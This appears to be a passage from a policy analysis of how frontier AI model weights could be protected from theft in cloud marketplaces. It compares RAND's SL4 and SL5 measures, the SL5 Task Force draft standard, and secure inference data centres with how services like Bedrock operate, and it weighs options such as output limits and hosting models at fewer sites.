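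At SL4, the weights stay in a protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. Special-purpose hardware handles every outside connection and can do little except accept requests and return answers. Third parties may never enter the setup, and a cloud company would need at least a separate room for the developer's machines. RAND also wanted confidential computing that resists physical attack. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these conditions, though "a more boutique service" might.

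Bedrock comes closest to having the simple interface. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude on Bedrock lacked features including web search, code execution and managed agents, so the service did little more than take requests and return answers.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave. RAND wanted hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable, to cap the data a protected setup can send out each year at a small share of the weights' size, and suggested 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 350 tokens of text per second. A group of chips that can write 10,000 tokens per second would have to sit idle more than 96% of the time.

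Developers could narrow this gap by keeping more of the output inside the setup and sending the rest in a smaller form. Many models write long reasoning that customers never see, which wouldn't need to leave the setup. The remaining tokens could be sent as token numbers, which take up about half as much space as text. If nine tenths of the tokens were hidden reasoning, the same group of chips would then exceed the limit by only about 40%. Models that produce images or sound would exceed it by far more.

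A 5% limit may also be too loose, since twenty setups could together leak the whole file within a year. For similar limits on researchers at SL3, RAND advised developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because compressed or partial copies can still work well. On that assumption, the allowance falls to about 35 tokens per second. RAND said the right threshold needed more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether output limits in general are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very disruptive.

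Under an output limit, every byte that leaves counts as a possible piece of the weights. The operator could allow more traffic if it could show that the answers contained nothing hidden. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the answers being sent, because an intruder who hides data in them has to change some of the words. The checks are meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and help a system move from SL3 to SL4. A marketplace might find them easier to accept than a strict output limit, but it would have to run them on machines that the intruder does not control.

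### A sealed module for the weights

For SL5, RAND wanted developers to keep weights on a completely isolated network, "except for production use". Several people would have to approve any data leaving the network. The data would leave on media such as optical discs, each able to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, with a total limit of 50 gigabytes a month. Researchers could work this way, but a company could not serve customers if every response had to leave on a disc.

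For production, RAND proposed a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and internet companies already use hardware security modules to guard secret keys. A module uses its key on request, for example to sign a message, but has no function for revealing it. RAND pointed to the keys at the top of the system that verifies websites' identities. Those keys have to support a worldwide service while staying extremely secret.

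A module for AI would hold the weights themselves, not just the key that decrypts them. It would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, and its circuits would make any other use impossible. A tamper-proof case would protect it from people with physical access. In today's confidential computing, by contrast, an approved program handles the weights, and a flaw in that program could leak them. An attacker who took over the server around a sealed module could still send it requests, but could not command it to output the weights file.

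The hardware would be hard to build because a frontier model, unlike a tiny signing key, needs a terabyte of memory and many chips exchanging data at high speed. Either one case would have to enclose all of them, or separate modules would need secure links to each other. Technicians also could not simply open a case to replace a broken chip. RAND said in 2024 that production models needed more research and development before they could meet SL5.

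SL5 also requires operators to put security ahead of keeping the service running, and a customer that relies on the model, such as a bank, would probably object to that. In RAND's example, engineers would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault in production.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft standard mainly for an AI company that is close to fully automating its own research. They argue that a frontier model's value at that stage comes increasingly from the research it does for its developer rather than from sales to customers.

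The draft describes an isolated network for developing, training and internally using models. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain every system that needs direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not link them directly over a network. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, so the weights should stay safe even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Researchers work outside the enclaves, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments.

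The control specifications rule out serving outside customers. They prohibit external network connections, and where the underlying US government standard covers the separation of public-facing systems, Thiergart and colleagues write that the network has "no publicly accessible system components". In the draft, "deployment" refers to use inside the company.

| Requirement in the draft | A marketplace today |
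|---|---|
| No connections to outside networks | Customers send requests from outside all day |
| Transfers too large for an enclave's limit, such as a full copy of the weights, go on encrypted physical media | Operators copy weights over the cloud's own network |
| Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave | Outgoing traffic grows with sales |
| Outside data, including prompts, waits in a separate area until it passes screening | Customers expect answers to start within seconds |
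| Only tested and signed code runs near the weights | Mantle, on Bedrock, accepts only signed updates |
| AI chips keep out the computer that hosts them and resist tampering | Nvidia's current protections exclude physical attacks |
| Two people with the highest clearance must be present in secure areas, and everyone else needs an escort | AWS staff request time-limited access to part of a building |

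A cloud company could meet some of these requirements. It could deliver weights by hand to enclaves in several countries, and Bedrock's rule on signed updates is already similar to the draft's rule. But no marketplace could ban outside connections and still respond to customers' requests.

The screening rule would be a problem even if the Task Force allowed an outside connection. Automated checks might be quick, but people would have to review at least some of the suspicious prompts. Thiergart and colleagues also accept that the best available screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers. A public service receives prompts at all hours from strangers, some of whom will be attackers.

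The data limit depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This isn't the case for a busy public service, where a single group of chips can send out more data as text in a year than the whole model contains. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves. They also suggest sending out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave can carry out. The second idea works for research but not for a customer paying for the strongest model's full answer.

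The isolated network can include remote offices if each one meets every SL5 requirement. A government agency with its own secure rooms might therefore be able to use a model as if the agency were one of the developer's offices. That goes beyond what the draft says, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

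Developers decide which of their models need SL5 protection, so a developer could follow the draft fully and still sell a weaker model on Bedrock. The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the industry will probably reach automated AI research before SL5 if current trends continue.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

The Task Force's draft is meant to protect a company's research network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility for the narrower purpose of running models that are already trained.

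The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts, so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the others. It connects them with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A simple data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Engineers would also formally verify the rules for passing messages between the parts, proving mathematically that the rules keep protected data in the parts where it belongs.

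With such links, requests could come in through one diode and answers could leave through another. An intruder who sent in malicious code could not use the same link to receive the weights. The outgoing link still has to carry answers, so the system must ensure that nothing else passes through it, which is presumably the purpose of the separated parts and the proofs.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from March, describes similar choices for protecting an AI data centre from a state attacker. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began by removing every step and feature the facility could do without. The resulting design has no network connections, runs fixed software on custom equipment, and tolerates delays and interruptions. Few people are on site, and what anyone brings in is tightly controlled. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a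 general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, Amazon could not bring Bedrock's existing regions to SL5 through gradual improvements.

RAND's August design allows some connectivity, but it too has fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But a marketplace has to add models and features constantly to keep its customers, and each new version of a model such as Fable would have to enter the sealed facility through a carefully controlled process.

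RAND now says developers could build such a facility with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The facility's narrower purpose probably explains much of the change, because engineers can check a machine that only runs finished models far more thoroughly than a whole research network. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim rests on engineering analysis rather than experience with a working facility.

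### Fewer customers, but not fewer copies

Developers often respond to a dangerous model by limiting who can use it, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models since April 2026. But serving fewer customers does not by itself reduce the number of copies a thief could steal.

Each customer invited to use Mythos Preview on Bedrock needed a separate AWS account approved by the marketplace's staff, usually within a day. A separate limit to one region kept the number of copies of the weights down, since Anthropic and Amazon could have served even those few customers from thirty regions.

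The weights of Mythos 5 had no such limit, because Fable 5 uses the same weights. Fable 5 was released publicly on 9 June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026), and by 1 July it was active in five Bedrock regions. A thief could have stolen the Mythos 5 weights from any of those regions, even one that no invited customer had used.

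A developer can change who has access to a model by editing a list of accounts, without moving the weights. After an American export order in June, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept their access to the Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access. The Preview's weights must therefore still have been in service somewhere. A week later, the US government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

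Serving even a small group of customers can require another copy of the weights. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that verified public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Few organisations qualify, but Amazon still had to put the weights in GovCloud to serve them.

Invitation-only access helps against misuse and distillation. It can also make weight theft harder, because an intruder who wants to hide stolen weights in ordinary answers needs accounts to receive them, and a few dozen invited companies are easier to watch than millions of customers. They also generate less traffic, so the operator can set a much lower limit on outgoing data, though this helps only if the operator does lower it.

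### Limiting where a model runs

The most direct way to reduce the number of copies is to host the model at fewer sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, even after release. Customers' rules about where their data may go make this harder. In June 2026, customers could call Anthropic's generally available models on Bedrock from 27 regions. In seven of these, they could keep a request within the region, which required a copy of the weights there. Three of the seven were in the United States, two in Europe, and one each in Japan and Australia.

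With four sites, one in each of those areas, customers could still have kept their data in the same part of the world, but a fault at one site would have left its whole area without a local service. Using only American sites would have meant even fewer copies, but it would have lost customers who must keep their data elsewhere. Some customers presumably care enough about location to pay the 10% surcharge for processing in one region.

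Delay is a weaker objection to having fewer sites. Sydney is about 12,000 kilometres from Oregon, and a signal takes at least 0.12 seconds to travel there and back through optical fibre. An agent that makes 100 requests in a row would lose at least 12 seconds. Such delays could disrupt a spoken conversation, but would matter little to someone waiting several minutes for a model to write a program. Customers who choose global routing already accept that their requests may travel far.

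Chips and electricity are a more serious constraint. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that inference and continuing research appear to account for a growing share of AI infrastructure spending, and that some analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, predicts that energy shortages and slow permitting will push many new data centres outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. A developer that refuses to use those sites for its best model may have to turn customers away, though it could still run less valuable models there.

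A cloud company's regions share administrators and software, so taking the weights off all of its machines would protect them better than taking them out of half its regions. A developer could do this and stay in the marketplaces by running the model in its own secured facilities while a cloud company still finds customers and bills them. Claude Platform on AWS already separates billing from operation, although Anthropic currently runs it on AWS machines. In its own building, Anthropic could install slow network cables and decide who enters, which it cannot do on Bedrock. A compromise might be a locked room in an AWS data centre, with Anthropic controlling who enters, and Anthropic might be able to count the cost towards the $110 billion it has promised to spend with Amazon.

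The risk is losing customers who want no one but the cloud company to handle their data. Cloud marketplaces brought Anthropic roughly $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, but only part of that would be at risk, since many customers care more about their existing contract and bill than about who runs the machines.

Government cloud regions meet RAND's SL3 preference for a dedicated cloud network, but not all of its SL4 measures. They make a model safer from theft only if the developer keeps its weights out of ordinary regions. If Mythos 5.2 shares its weights with Fable 5.2, as the two earlier models did, a thief can target a copy serving the public instead of the one in GovCloud. Selling a model only in government regions would mean giving up nearly all of its commercial customers.

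A developer could also release each new model through its own service first and send it to marketplaces later, which would protect it from theft there while it is newest. Marketplaces brought in about $300 million a week for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but each week of delay would cost much less than that, because customers could keep using the previous model. If Anthropic waited six weeks with each Fable release, marketplace customers would have the newest model for only about five of every eleven weeks. Some would switch to Anthropic's direct service, and others to a competitor.

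A developer could also keep its strongest model off the marketplaces permanently and sell smaller ones there. A thief could steal a smaller model faster, but would get a less capable one. At one megabit per second, a 100-gigabyte file takes about nine days to send, a tenth of the time for a terabyte. RAND warned that limits on outgoing data might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous, so a developer has to judge each model by its abilities as well as its size.

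A developer could run its strongest model in a few facilities it controls, with strict output limits, and sell smaller models everywhere. This would fall well short of SL5, but it would take the strongest weights out of the fleets that cloud companies operate. The main obstacle is competition, because a developer that did this alone would have less capacity to sell and more demanding customers to persuade, while its rivals offered their best models on every marketplace. IAPS argues more broadly that companies tend to spend too little on security because other people bear much of the harm from a theft.
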